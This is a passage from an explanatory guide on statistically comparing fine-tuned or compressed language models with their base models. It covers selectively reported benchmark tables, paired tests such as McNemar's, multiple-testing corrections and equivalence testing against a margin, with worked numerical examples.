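This is accurate enough to show roughly how capable a model is, but not to find a hidden loss of 1 or 2 points. An interval that contains the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide, so even the legal model's 6.5-point loss on tool use would be well inside it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a program to identify the most reliable predictions. Even among the fifth it ranked as most reliable, half the predictions were off by more than 1.83 points.

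The results for newly released models make predictions of missing scores look more accurate than they are. With ten known scores, the median error was 2.57 points, but the calculation counts those ten scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with only 21 scores, nearly half of the predictions are therefore correct by definition.

A selective table would also bias BenchPress's predictions. The fine-tuned model would match or beat its base model on every known score, so the fine-tuned model's offset would be too high and BenchPress would tend to predict gains on the omitted tasks too. The predictions might be better if other models in the collection had specialized in a similar way. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model with no close neighbor in the data, and a model with unusual losses from fine-tuning may not have one.

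What a reader can conclude depends on why the scores are missing. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (2019) notes that most theory about filling in such tables assumes that every cell has the same chance of being visible. If the chances differ but the reader can estimate them, the reader can correct for the difference by weighting the visible scores. For example, a score with a one-in-four chance of appearing can count four times, to stand in for similar scores that are missing. This correction doesn't work for a table that reports only matches and wins, because losses have no chance of appearing and the table therefore contains none to weight.

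*Matrix completion with data-dependent missingness probabilities* (2021) covers the case in which the chance of seeing a score depends on the score itself. Its guarantee requires that chance to change gradually with the score, but a selective table omits every score below the base model's, and this cut-off differs from task to task.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the gaps in their data aren't random, since popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented. They also warn that developers' reported scores may be too favorable. Their tests can't measure how these biases affect predictions of missing scores, because they could only hide scores that someone had published. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which tries another method on the same collection, also notes that a score missing from the start has no true value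 to check a prediction against. If developers tend to withhold bad scores, predictions of the missing ones will probably be too high.

BenchPress can still help a reader decide which missing tasks to run. A very uncertain prediction on a task that matters to the buyer is a good reason to test that task first.

### Run the omitted tasks

If both models' weights are available, the reader can run the omitted tasks. This takes more work than the other checks, but it requires no assumption about how the developer chose the rows. The company's twelve omitted tasks have 200 items each, so running them once on both models requires 4,800 answers. That takes little compute for short questions, but may take a lot for tasks in which an agent works for hours.

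A reader can estimate the suite average by rerunning only a sample of the omitted tasks. If the reader picked four of the twelve at random and the reruns reproduced the original differences, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, less than half that of the bell-curve estimate. The sample has to be random, because choosing the tasks where the reader most expects a loss would make the model look worse than it is.

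The reader should also rerun some of the printed tasks. If those results are far from the published ones, the two setups probably differ, and the new losses may not be comparable with the old gains. Rerunning the printed tasks also matters when the reader uses new items, because luck affects which tasks are printed. If the models are equally good and each task has 500 items, the printed tasks average +1.24 points and the omitted ones −1.24. On new items, the omitted tasks would average about zero, and combining them with the old printed results would give a false suite average of +0.6.

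If the weights aren't available, the reader can test both models on the missing tasks through the developer's online service, provided it still offers them. Otherwise only the developer can supply the missing results, and the most useful request is for the full list of tasks it ran.

### Which claims remain justified

For a reported task, a reader can usually accept that the fine-tuned model scored at least as high as its base model on that test, but should not assume that it is better at the task. The stricter threshold for selected results is 2.24 standard errors, or 5.4 points on the company's 200-item tasks. The largest gain among the company's eight reported tasks was 5.0 points, so none meets that threshold for a real improvement. The gain on contract questions is still the most promising result, and a law firm could reasonably test the model on its own documents.

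A reader can count an omitted task as a loss only if they know that the developer ran it and dropped it because of the result. Even then, the loss may be a single item or 30 points, and some of it may be bad luck. If nobody outside the company knows whether it ran the task, the omission isn't evidence of a loss or a tie. Readers looking for possible losses can start with tasks far from the training material, where losses were more common in the full comparisons.

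The eight rows show only that the fine-tuned model did at least as well as its base model on those eight tests. They don't show that it improved on average or lost nothing elsewhere. A reader who learns that there were 20 tasks and that the other twelve were losses can also conclude that the model lost on most of the suite and that its average gain was at most half a point. The reader still can't tell whether that average was negative, as it was here, until someone finds the missing results or reruns those tasks.

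## How should the two models be compared, on one task and on many?

Anyone who runs the missing tasks needs to test both models under fair conditions and distinguish real differences from chance. They should also keep both models' results on every item, because two average scores contain much less information.

### Fair conditions for both models

Both models should answer the same items, and the same version of the harness should score them by the same rules. Both also need a high enough output limit to finish their answers. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) limited gpt-oss-20b to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 128,000, and its average score fell from 65.6% to 58.6%. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write longer reasoning, a low limit can hide its gains, but giving only the fine-tuned model a higher limit would exaggerate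 them.

Using the same prompt for both models can be unfair to one of them. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without their chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. Some base models may do better without one. The tester should therefore give each model a format that suits it, as in the medical study, and put equal effort into finding both formats, using items that are not in the test. The tester should choose each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, in the same way.

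Other conditions can also change scores by several points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on different computer clusters, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, varied by up to 8 points. In the two harnesses they tried, one model scored 26.6% both times, while another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Even with everything else fixed, scores on the 30 problems varied by up to 15 points between runs, because the models' output is partly random. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

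A tester can check the setup by comparing the base model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. If the setup shows a difference there, it will also show false differences between two models.

### Reasoning gains measured from too low a start

Chandak and colleagues suspected that the base models scored low in the seven reinforcement-learning papers because the papers used the wrong answer format, missed correct answers when extracting them, set an unsuitable temperature or token limit, or left worked examples out of the prompt. If the training mainly taught the models to cope with such conditions, a better prompt could achieve the same improvement without training.

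*Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 28.8 points, rewarding answers at random by 21.4, and rewarding only the right format by 16.4. The paper's score for the base model was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Measured from that higher score, the gains would shrink to roughly 14, 6 and 1 points.

However, this subtraction uses scores from two different harnesses. A better harness might also have raised the trained models' scores, in which case the original gains might stand. To find out, someone would have to run the base and trained models under the same conditions, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their models and the models' answers to each item. Their evidence shows that the claimed gains are unproven, not that they are false.

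Hochlehnert and colleagues ran base and trained models in the same evaluation harness and got mixed results. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. In the new tests, the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for their base model, and the researchers found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, trained from the same base model, scored 37.0% and improved on other tests too. Another method, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

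The problem also occurs outside language models. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. Sixty of them understated how well the standard methods performed.

### Comparing the answers item by item

Suppose that a base model gets 62% of 1,000 items right and a fine-tuned model gets 59%. A two-by-two table shows how their answers overlap:

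| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 545 | 75 | 620 |
| **Base model wrong** | 45 | 335 | 380 |
| **Total** | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

The models disagree on 75 + 45 = 120 items, so the disagreement rate is 12%. To find the standard error, give each item a value of +1 if only the fine-tuned model got it right, −1 if only the base model did, and 0 otherwise. The average value is (45 − 75)/1,000 = −0.03, which is the difference of −3.0 points. The squared values are 1 on the 120 disagreements and 0 elsewhere, so they average 0.12. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

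variance = 0.12 − 0.03² = 0.1191

standard error = √(0.1191/1,000) = 0.0109, or about 1.1 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −5.1 to −0.9 points. It excludes zero, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Someone with only the two averages would have to treat them as independent. The variance of each model's score on a single item is then the share right times the share wrong, and the two variances add up:

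standard error = √((0.62 × 0.38 + 0.59 × 0.41)/1,000) = 0.0219, or about 2.2 points

The interval is now −7.3 to +1.3 points, which includes zero. This calculation allows for one model getting harder items by chance, which can't happen when both models answer the same items. An independent comparison would need about 4,000 items per model to match the precision of the paired comparison with 1,000.

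When the true difference is zero, the standard error is the square root of the disagreement rate divided by the number of items. With 500 items and 12% disagreement, that is √(0.12/500) = 0.0155, the 1.55 points used in the earlier calculations.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this approach for language models and recommended it whenever two models answer the same questions. In Miller's terms, pairing helps because the models tend to find the same questions easy or hard. If *r* is the correlation between their results on each item, then

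(paired standard error)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*

where *a* and *b* are the standard errors of the two models' separate scores. In the example *r* is 0.75, which halves the standard error.

Pairing doesn't always help this much. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. The paired standard error was about 1.3 points and the unpaired one about 1.6, and using one instead of the other barely changed which differences were significant. Most of the pairs were unrelated models. A fine-tuned model and its base should usually agree more than unrelated models do, but that depends on how much fine-tuning changed the model.

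The formulas also assume that the items are independent. In MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, each question appears in ten languages, so a model that fails a question in one language will probably fail it in others. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Treating each group of related items as a unit corrects for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, for example, draws random samples of questions together with all their paraphrases.

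### An exact test for a loss

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947. If the two models are equally good, each of the 120 disagreements is as likely to favor one model as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how often 120 tosses would produce at least 75 heads:

*p* = [C(120, 75) + C(120, 76) + … + C(120, 120)] / 2¹²⁰ ≈ 0.0039

C(120, 75) is the number of ways to choose 75 tosses out of 120. Equally good models would show a loss at least this large about once in 250 comparisons. This version of the test is one-sided because it checks only for losses, which suits a tester who decided beforehand to ask whether fine-tuning had made the model worse. The *p*-value doubles to about 0.008 when testing for a difference in either direction.

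The 880 items on which the models agree don't affect the result, but the number of disagreements does. If the base model had won 165 of 300 disagreements, the difference would still be −3.0 points, but the *p*-value would be about 0.047. Two tables with the same pair of averages can therefore give very different evidence.

Repeated runs should not be counted as new items. Suppose a tester runs the 1,000 items eight times and each model gives the same answers every time. Counting every answer separately would give 600 losses and 360 gains, and the standard error would seem to fall from 1.1 to 0.4 points, although the tester had learned nothing new. The tester should first average each model's results on each item. The differences can then be fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Kübler and colleagues instead reverse the sign of each item's difference at random, many times, and count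 how often the average loss is at least as large as the observed one.

When a model's answers vary between runs, averaging repeated runs can make a comparison much more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the randomness in models' answers from the luck in which questions a test contains. Averaging runs reduces the first but not the second. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models scoring near 50% must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the models' results on each question reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

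An average over many runs measures how often a single answer is right. Wang imagines one model that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 90% of the time. If users ask each question many times and take the most common answer, both models will almost always be right, so a higher average score may make no difference to those users.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless people will use the model at that setting. Doing so changes how the model behaves and can make the score depend more on which questions the test happens to include.

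### Small losses in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues wanted to know when a compressed model has really become worse. They ran several models before and after compression on up to six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, and pooled the items for a one-sided McNemar test.

They began with changes that should not affect quality, such as running the model again or using a different type of processor. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, 1.3% to 2.8% of the items still changed between right and wrong, because small rounding errors can lead a model to choose different words. None of these changes produced a significant loss. Some of the compressed versions did:

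| Model and change | Disagreement rate (%) | Difference (points) | *p*-value, pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same setup again | 1.3 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, different processor | 2.7 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit numbers throughout | 8.7 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit working memory | 9.0 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6 | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit working memory | 4.2 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

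Two of the compressed 8B versions had disagreement rates of about 9%, but only one of them lost accuracy.

The smallest significant loss in the pooled test was 0.3 points, in the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. That model lost 453 items and gained 395, out of 20,282. The evidence for this loss is weaker than for the others. Kübler and colleagues applied three tests to each model and flagged it if any of them gave a *p*-value below 0.05. A strict correction for three tests would require a *p*-value below 0.017, and this result does not meet that threshold.

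Most benchmarks are far too small to detect such a loss. By Miller's formula, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. If the two models disagree on 12% of items, that is about 7 points for a task with 200 items and 3 points for one with 1,000. Detecting a loss of 1 point would require more than 9,000 items.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing items on which a model's result is unlikely to change. They ran the 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, and its result never varied on 5,604 of the 12,032 items. The remaining items included 86% of the changes they had seen in one compressed model and 89% of those in another.

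This shortcut is riskier for fine-tuned models than for compressed ones. A fine-tuned model can't do better than its base model on items the base model always gets right, or worse on items it always gets wrong. Compression mostly changes answers that were already uncertain, but fine-tuning can destroy knowledge that the base model had reliably. Removing the items the base model always got right could hide that damage.

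### An average over the suite

With many tasks, the tester should fix the list before seeing any results and keep every task in the average. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the standard errors of the differences on *T* independent tasks, the standard error of the average is

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*²_T) / *T*

With a standard error of 2.4 points for each of the legal company's 20 differences, the standard error of their average is about 0.55 points. The average change across the full suite is −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +0.1. A loss is likely, but the interval barely includes zero, so no change is still possible.

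That interval applies to new items from the same 20 tasks. Conclusions about other tasks are less certain, because fine-tuning affects some abilities more than others. If the 20 tasks were a random sample of everything the company's customers do, the interval would run from −2.4 to +0.4. Developers rarely choose tasks at random, so even this interval may be too narrow.

Tasks of different sizes raise another problem. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of the plain Llama 3.1 8B model whose developers had set many of its weights to zero and then trained it again. The two averages at the bottom of this table can be calculated from their results:

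| Benchmark | Items | Original model (%) | Modified model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,761 | 46.4 | 46.5 | +0.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 1,192 | 29.6 | 28.5 | −1.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 8.0 | 13.3 | +5.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 19.0 | 12.7 | −6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 12,032 | 32.9 | 29.4 | −3.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 38.5 | 46.6 | +8.1 |
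| **Average, each benchmark counted equally** | | | | **+0.4** |
| **Average, each item counted equally** | | | | **−2.6** |

The fine-tuned model gained slightly on one average and lost clearly on the other. Counting items equally gives MMLU-Pro almost half of the total weight. Counting benchmarks equally gives the 541 instruction-following items as much influence as the 12,032 knowledge items. The average by benchmark is also less precise, with a 95% interval of about ±1.0 point, compared with ±0.6 for the average by item. A selective table would show only three rows, with an average gain of 4.5 points, so readers would not see that the two full averages disagree.

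Neither weighting is correct for every purpose. A buyer could weight the tasks by how often their staff will do each kind of work, and a developer could choose weights that reflect the intended use. Both should choose the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the average that suits them. Wang warns that a plain average of a test with about 10,000 questions and one with about 100 may be less informative than the large test alone. Wang suggests first dividing each task's difference by its standard error and checking whether the results favor the same model.

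Near-duplicate tasks distort an average in a similar way. Suppose the legal company had included three versions of its contract test, all with a gain of 5.0 points. The average, now over 22 tasks, would rise from −1.0 to about −0.5 without any change in the model. The standard error would also be too small, because the formula would treat three measurements of nearly the same thing as independent. The company could avoid both problems by averaging the three versions and counting the result as one task.

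### Testing whether any task got worse

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to test whether a model got worse on at least one task, which an average can hide. The table applies them to the legal company's 20 tasks, assuming 12% disagreement and normally distributed errors:

| Test | Method | *p*-value for the company | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Treats all the items as one large task | 0.03 | Gains cancel losses, or large unaffected tasks hide a loss on a small one |
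| Max drop | Finds the task with the largest loss in standard errors, then simulates how large the worst loss would be by chance | 0.08 | Small losses are spread over many tasks |
| Fisher's method | Adds up −2 × log *p* over the tasks and compares the total with what chance would produce | 0.01 | The tasks overlap, or most of them are unaffected |

The pooled test found a loss because the company's losses outweighed its gains. It would find nothing in the earlier example with ten true gains and ten true losses of 4 points. Fisher's method would detect those losses easily, because a gain has a one-sided *p*-value near 1, which adds almost nothing to the total and so can't cancel a loss.

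Kübler and colleagues confirmed these strengths and weaknesses in simulations with up to 20 tasks. The pooled test was the most sensitive when every task got slightly worse, the max drop test was the most sensitive when only one did, and Fisher's method was in between. Among the real models they tested, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights lost 17 science items on GPQA and gained only 4. The pooled *p*-value was 0.21, because GPQA contributes less than 5% of the items. The other two tests gave *p*-values of about 0.01, so this version also counts as significantly worse, although it lost only 0.1 points overall.

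A tester who runs all three tests and reports whichever finds a loss can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%. The max drop test and Fisher's method also depend on how the tester divides the suite into tasks. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, and counting it as 14 tasks instead of one can change both *p*-values. The pooled test gives the same result either way, because every item keeps the same weight.

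### Finding which tasks changed, and how many

These tests don't identify which task got worse. To find out, the tester can test each task separately and correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the *p*-value threshold by that number, so for 20 tasks a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection but can find more real changes. The tester sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. In the company's suite, the smallest *p*-value for a loss is about 0.004, for tool use. This is larger than 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the procedure stops at once. The company has good evidence that at least one ability got worse, but it would need to test tool use on more items before saying that tool use did.

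A correction for multiple tests should count every fine-tuned version the developer compared, not just every task. Five versions and 20 tasks make 100 comparisons with the base model. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, uncorrected tests on all pairs of four equally good models found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Among the six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs seemed to differ significantly before correction, but only 3 did afterward. One of those three was not significant under another reasonable correction method, because its *p*-value was 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate paired, grouped and corrected results from a harness's output files.

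A developer may also want to know on how many tasks the model really improved. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, adapted a method that gives a cautious minimum. It first combines the *p*-values from all the datasets to test whether there is an improvement on at least one. It then removes the smallest *p*-value and combines the rest to test for at least two, and continues until a combined result is no longer significant. If the datasets are independent, the developer can combine the *p*-values with Fisher's method. Otherwise, a Bonferroni version multiplies the smallest remaining *p*-value by the number remaining.

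Dror and colleagues applied this method to Mate and Redshift, two programs that analyze the grammar of sentences. Mate scored higher on all seven kinds of text they examined, but only two of the differences were significant on their own. The Bonferroni version supports an improvement on at least one kind of text. Fisher's supports an improvement on at least five, but doesn't identify which five. Fisher's count is higher because four of the other *p*-values were between 0.08 and 0.10, and that many low values are unlikely to occur by chance.

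Overlapping datasets make Fisher's count unreliable. In a simulation with 100 datasets, some of them correlated, and no true improvements, Fisher's count found at least one improvement 23% of the time, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version and 94% for a simple count of significant results. Such overlap is common in practice. For example, the researchers' 12 word-similarity datasets include WS-353 and two subsets of it.

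The *p*-values must also be one-sided. In a comparison of two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages, Holm's procedure picked out six languages. The program under study had scored lower on three of them, Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, so the *p*-values evidently measured differences in either direction. A developer who used two-sided *p*-values in this way could count a significant loss as an improvement.

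For the legal company's full suite, Fisher's version of the count finds a loss on at least one task but does not establish a gain on any task, since the combined *p*-value for a gain is about 0.8. Applying the same method to only the eight printed rows would give a *p*-value of 0.03, and a reader would conclude that the model had truly improved on at least one task.

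## What would it take to say that a model matches its base?

The legal company announced that its model "matches or beats" the base model on eight tests. Significance tests detect differences, so they can support "beats" but not "matches". To show a match, a developer has to state the largest difference it would accept and then rule out anything larger.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

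A test with too few items can miss a real difference. In the worked example with 1,000 items, a loss of 3.0 points was significant, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to −0.9. With 200 items and the same disagreement rate, the interval around the same loss would run from −7.8 to +1.8, and the developer could report "no significant difference". A 200-item test would miss a true loss of 3 points about three times in four. If readers accepted such results as matches, the easiest way for developers to claim a match would be to test on very few items.

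Even an exact tie on a small test is weak evidence that a model matches its base. Both of the company's models scored 70.0% on 200 general-knowledge items. With one model right and the other wrong on 12% of the items, the 95% interval for the difference is −4.8 to +4.8 points, so the fine-tuned model could be nearly 5 points worse.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on machine translation, uses a different kind of test for this reason. The paper describes the test as shifting the burden of proof, so that researchers have to demonstrate equivalence.

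### Equal scores can hide changed answers

Two models with the same score may get different items right. In the general-knowledge tie, 12% disagreement means that the fine-tuned model missed 12 items its base got right and got 12 others right that its base missed.

When a compressed model gets the same score as its original, the two often get different items right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected public item-by-item results for 1,707 pairs, each a compressed model and its original on one task. In 145 pairs the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. The median disagreement rate among the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, both models scored 42.9% on 198 geography questions, but compression had turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. Exact ties are more likely on small tests like this one, so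 that case is not typical.

Fine-tuning can also change many of a model's answers while barely changing its score. In the Qwen2.5 model that Harmon and colleagues tested, the score rose by only about one point, but about 17% of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The disagreement rate misses some changes, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another. When Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems, their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but 17.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong, and 28.7% changed in some way. An equivalence test on accuracy can therefore show that two models are right about equally often, but not that users will get the same answers.

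### Two tests against a margin

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, often abbreviated to TOST. The developer first declares a margin *m*, such as 2 points. One test asks whether the data rule out a loss of *m* or more, and the other whether they rule out a gain of *m* or more. With a measured difference *d* and a paired standard error *s*, the model passes at the 5% level if

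(*d* + *m*)/*s* > 1.645 and (*m* − *d*)/*s* > 1.645

Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 1.0 point lower on 5,000 items, and the two models disagree on 12% of them. The standard error is 0.49 points, so with a 2-point margin the two values are 1.0/0.49 = 2.0 and 3.0/0.49 = 6.1. Both exceed 1.645, so the developer can say that the models match within 2 points. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which uses this test, reports the larger of the two *p*-values as the result, because both tests have to succeed.

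Together, the two conditions require the whole 90% confidence interval, from *d* − 1.645*s* to *d* + 1.645*s*, to lie inside the margin. The true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so a false match has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a 95% interval would be stricter than necessary.

A difference can be significant, within the margin, both or neither. These examples assume 12% disagreement and a margin of ±2 points:

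| Items | Measured difference (points) | 90% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Match within ±2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0 | −4.0 to +4.0 | no | no |
| 1,000 | −3.0 | −4.8 to −1.2 | yes | no |
| 5,000 | 0.0 | −0.8 to +0.8 | no | yes |
| 5,000 | −1.0 | −1.8 to −0.2 | yes | yes |

Unlike "matches", the claim "matches or beats" allows a large gain, so the developer needs only the test for a loss, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. The model passes if *d* − 1.645*s* is above −*m*. With a 2-point margin, only three of the company's eight printed rows would pass: contract questions, clause classification and statute lookup. The general-knowledge tie would fail, since the data are consistent with a loss of up to 4.0 points.

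Even those three passes would be unreliable in a selective table. If the fine-tuned model is truly 2 points worse on a 200-item task, it has a 5% chance of passing the test. But the developer prints such a task only about 21% of the time, and always prints it when the model passes, so the model would pass on about 24% of the printed tasks of this kind.

### How many items a match requires

Singh gives a formula for planning such a test:

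items needed = disagreement rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ margin)²

The formula takes the rate and the margin as fractions, so 2 points is 0.02. With 12% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, it gives 0.12 × (2.487/0.02)², or about 1,855 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples that to about 7,420. With 500 items, the smallest usable margin is about 3.9 points.

The number 0.842 is meant to give the developer an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero, and it does in the one-sided test. In the two-sided test, the developer also fails if the measured difference is too high. This adds another 20% chance of failure and leaves only about a 60% chance of passing. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80% chance. The two-sided test then needs about 2,570 items for a margin of ±2 points, or a margin of about ±4.5 points with 500 items. Singh also writes that detecting a difference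 takes more items than showing equivalence at the same margin. With the corrected number, it takes fewer, about 2,355 for a 2-point difference.

| Disagreement rate | No more than 2 points worse | Within ±2 points | No more than 1 point worse | Within ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 773 | 1,071 | 3,092 | 4,282 |
| 12% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 7,420 | 10,277 |
| 18% | 2,783 | 3,854 | 11,129 | 15,415 |

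These figures all assume no true difference between the models. If the fine-tuned model is really 1 point worse, only 1 point separates it from a 2-point margin, and the developer needs about 7,400 items instead of 1,855. If it is 2 points worse, no number of items will give it a good chance of passing.

Singh's formula doesn't include a benchmark's difficulty. In Singh's data, compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 14.0% of MMLU items but only 4.8% of items in GPQA, a much harder science test. For a 2-point margin, the formula therefore requires 2,164 items for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA.

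Fine-tuned models may need more items than compressed ones, because fine-tuning is meant to change the model's answers, while compression is meant to preserve its calculations. The disagreement rate for Harmon and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model was 17%, well above Singh's median of 12.0%. But the rate depends on the training, and for Intellect-2 it was under 3%. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B lost 9.1% of the items on the MATH benchmark while its score fell by 6.5 points. It must have gained about 2.6%, which puts its disagreement rate at nearly 12%. A developer should measure the rate on a small trial set before deciding how many items to run.

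### What the public record of compressed models contains

Singh's 1,707 pairs come from an archive of models from around 2023 that volunteers compressed, and from a set of Llama 3.1 models that a company compressed and tested itself.

| | Volunteers' models | Company's models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median disagreement rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median difference in score, ignoring direction | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
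| Match within ±2 points | 68 (4.9%) | 53 (17.2%) |
| Significant difference | 371 (26.5%) | 19 (6.1%) |
| Neither | 967 (69.2%) | 240 (77.7%) |

The newer models had changed much less, but in both groups the median disagreement rate was about five times the median difference in score. For most pairs, the data couldn't establish either a match or a difference. Many of the tests were small, partly because Singh's records split MMLU into its separate subjects. The same models might well pass on the full benchmark.

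Singh also examined 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, or nearly so. They came from research papers, model cards and software companies' documentation. One was ineligible because its source made the comparison only in a table cell, not in words. Of the other 16, ten used only expressions such as "negligible" or "matches", and six gave a measured result. None of the 16 declared a margin in advance or released item-by-item results for the tasks that the claim was about, although three released such results for other tasks.

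Five of the 16 sources reported too little for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough, or used a measure that the method couldn't handle. Singh checked the other 11 against a margin of 2 points, and ten had enough items. The paper on GPTQ, a popular compression method, had 1,838 items when the formula required 2,010. Singh had to estimate the disagreement rate used in that calculation from other models, and if the true rate were at the low end of the likely range, the paper would have had enough items. With the corrected multiplier, it would need about 1,890 items even at the low end, slightly more than it had, while the other ten would still have enough.

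The main fault in these claims was missing information, and Singh doesn't call any of them false. The 16 sources are not a representative sample, and all of them concern compression. Because the item counts combine several benchmarks, a large enough total doesn't show that a model matched its original on each one.

### Different, but within the margin

In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) report a difference that is real but within the margin. They gave language models the same kinds of logic puzzles in English and in Korean. This compares two languages rather than two models, but the statistics are the same. Before testing, they set a margin of ±10 points, the same tolerance they had used to sort puzzles into easy, medium and hard.

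Each model answered 900 matched pairs of items for three kinds of puzzle. Four of the 12 models in the analysis showed a significant difference between the languages by McNemar's test, but all 12 passed the equivalence test. The largest difference was 4.8 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its *p*-values imply a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 8 points, which excludes zero but lies inside the equivalence margin.

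Whether this counts as a match depends on the margin. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have failed at ±5 points, and Choi and colleagues say that passing does not imply equal accuracy. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for checking that translation hasn't moved puzzles into another difficulty class, but a company replacing one model with another would rarely accept a loss of 8 points.

The same thing can happen with a much narrower interval. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small reward-trained model with those of GPT-4o mini. On a 5-point scale, the 90% interval for the difference was +0.002 to +0.229, just above zero and just inside the margin of ±0.25.

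### Choosing a margin

A margin should reflect how a loss would affect the people who use the model. If a law firm asks 10,000 questions a month, a loss of 2 points means 200 more wrong answers, and the firm can decide whether it would accept that in return for better work on contracts. The same margin can be too large on an easy task. If the base model scores 98%, a loss of 2 points doubles the number of errors.

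*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 points because the groups of models it was meant to distinguish were 30 to 48 points apart. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Choosing a margin this way suits a study of large differences between groups, but it gives little evidence about whether users would notice a loss of 5 points.

Other researchers base the margin on how much individual scores vary. The translation paper used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations. This rule works badly for items scored only as right or wrong. If a model scores 70%, the standard deviation of a single item is about 46 points, so 0.2 standard deviations would allow a loss of about 9 points.

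A margin also has to be smaller than the effect the test is meant to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a 5-point margin to argue that two conditions were equivalent, but it had also set 5 points as the threshold for the effect in question. The paper acknowledges that its result is therefore compatible with such an effect. It compared only the averages of three runs because it had not linked results for individual items across conditions.

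Small losses can add up over successive versions. If five versions in a row each score 2 points lower than the one before, the last is 10 points worse than the original, even though each may be close to its predecessor. A developer can detect this by also comparing each new version with the original model.

Anyone making the claim must also specify whether the margin applies to an average or to each task. The 90% interval for the legal company's average over all 20 tasks is −1.9 to −0.1 points, so the company could truthfully say its model matches the base model within 2 points on average. But the interval for tool use alone is −10.5 to −2.5 points, which is entirely outside the margin.

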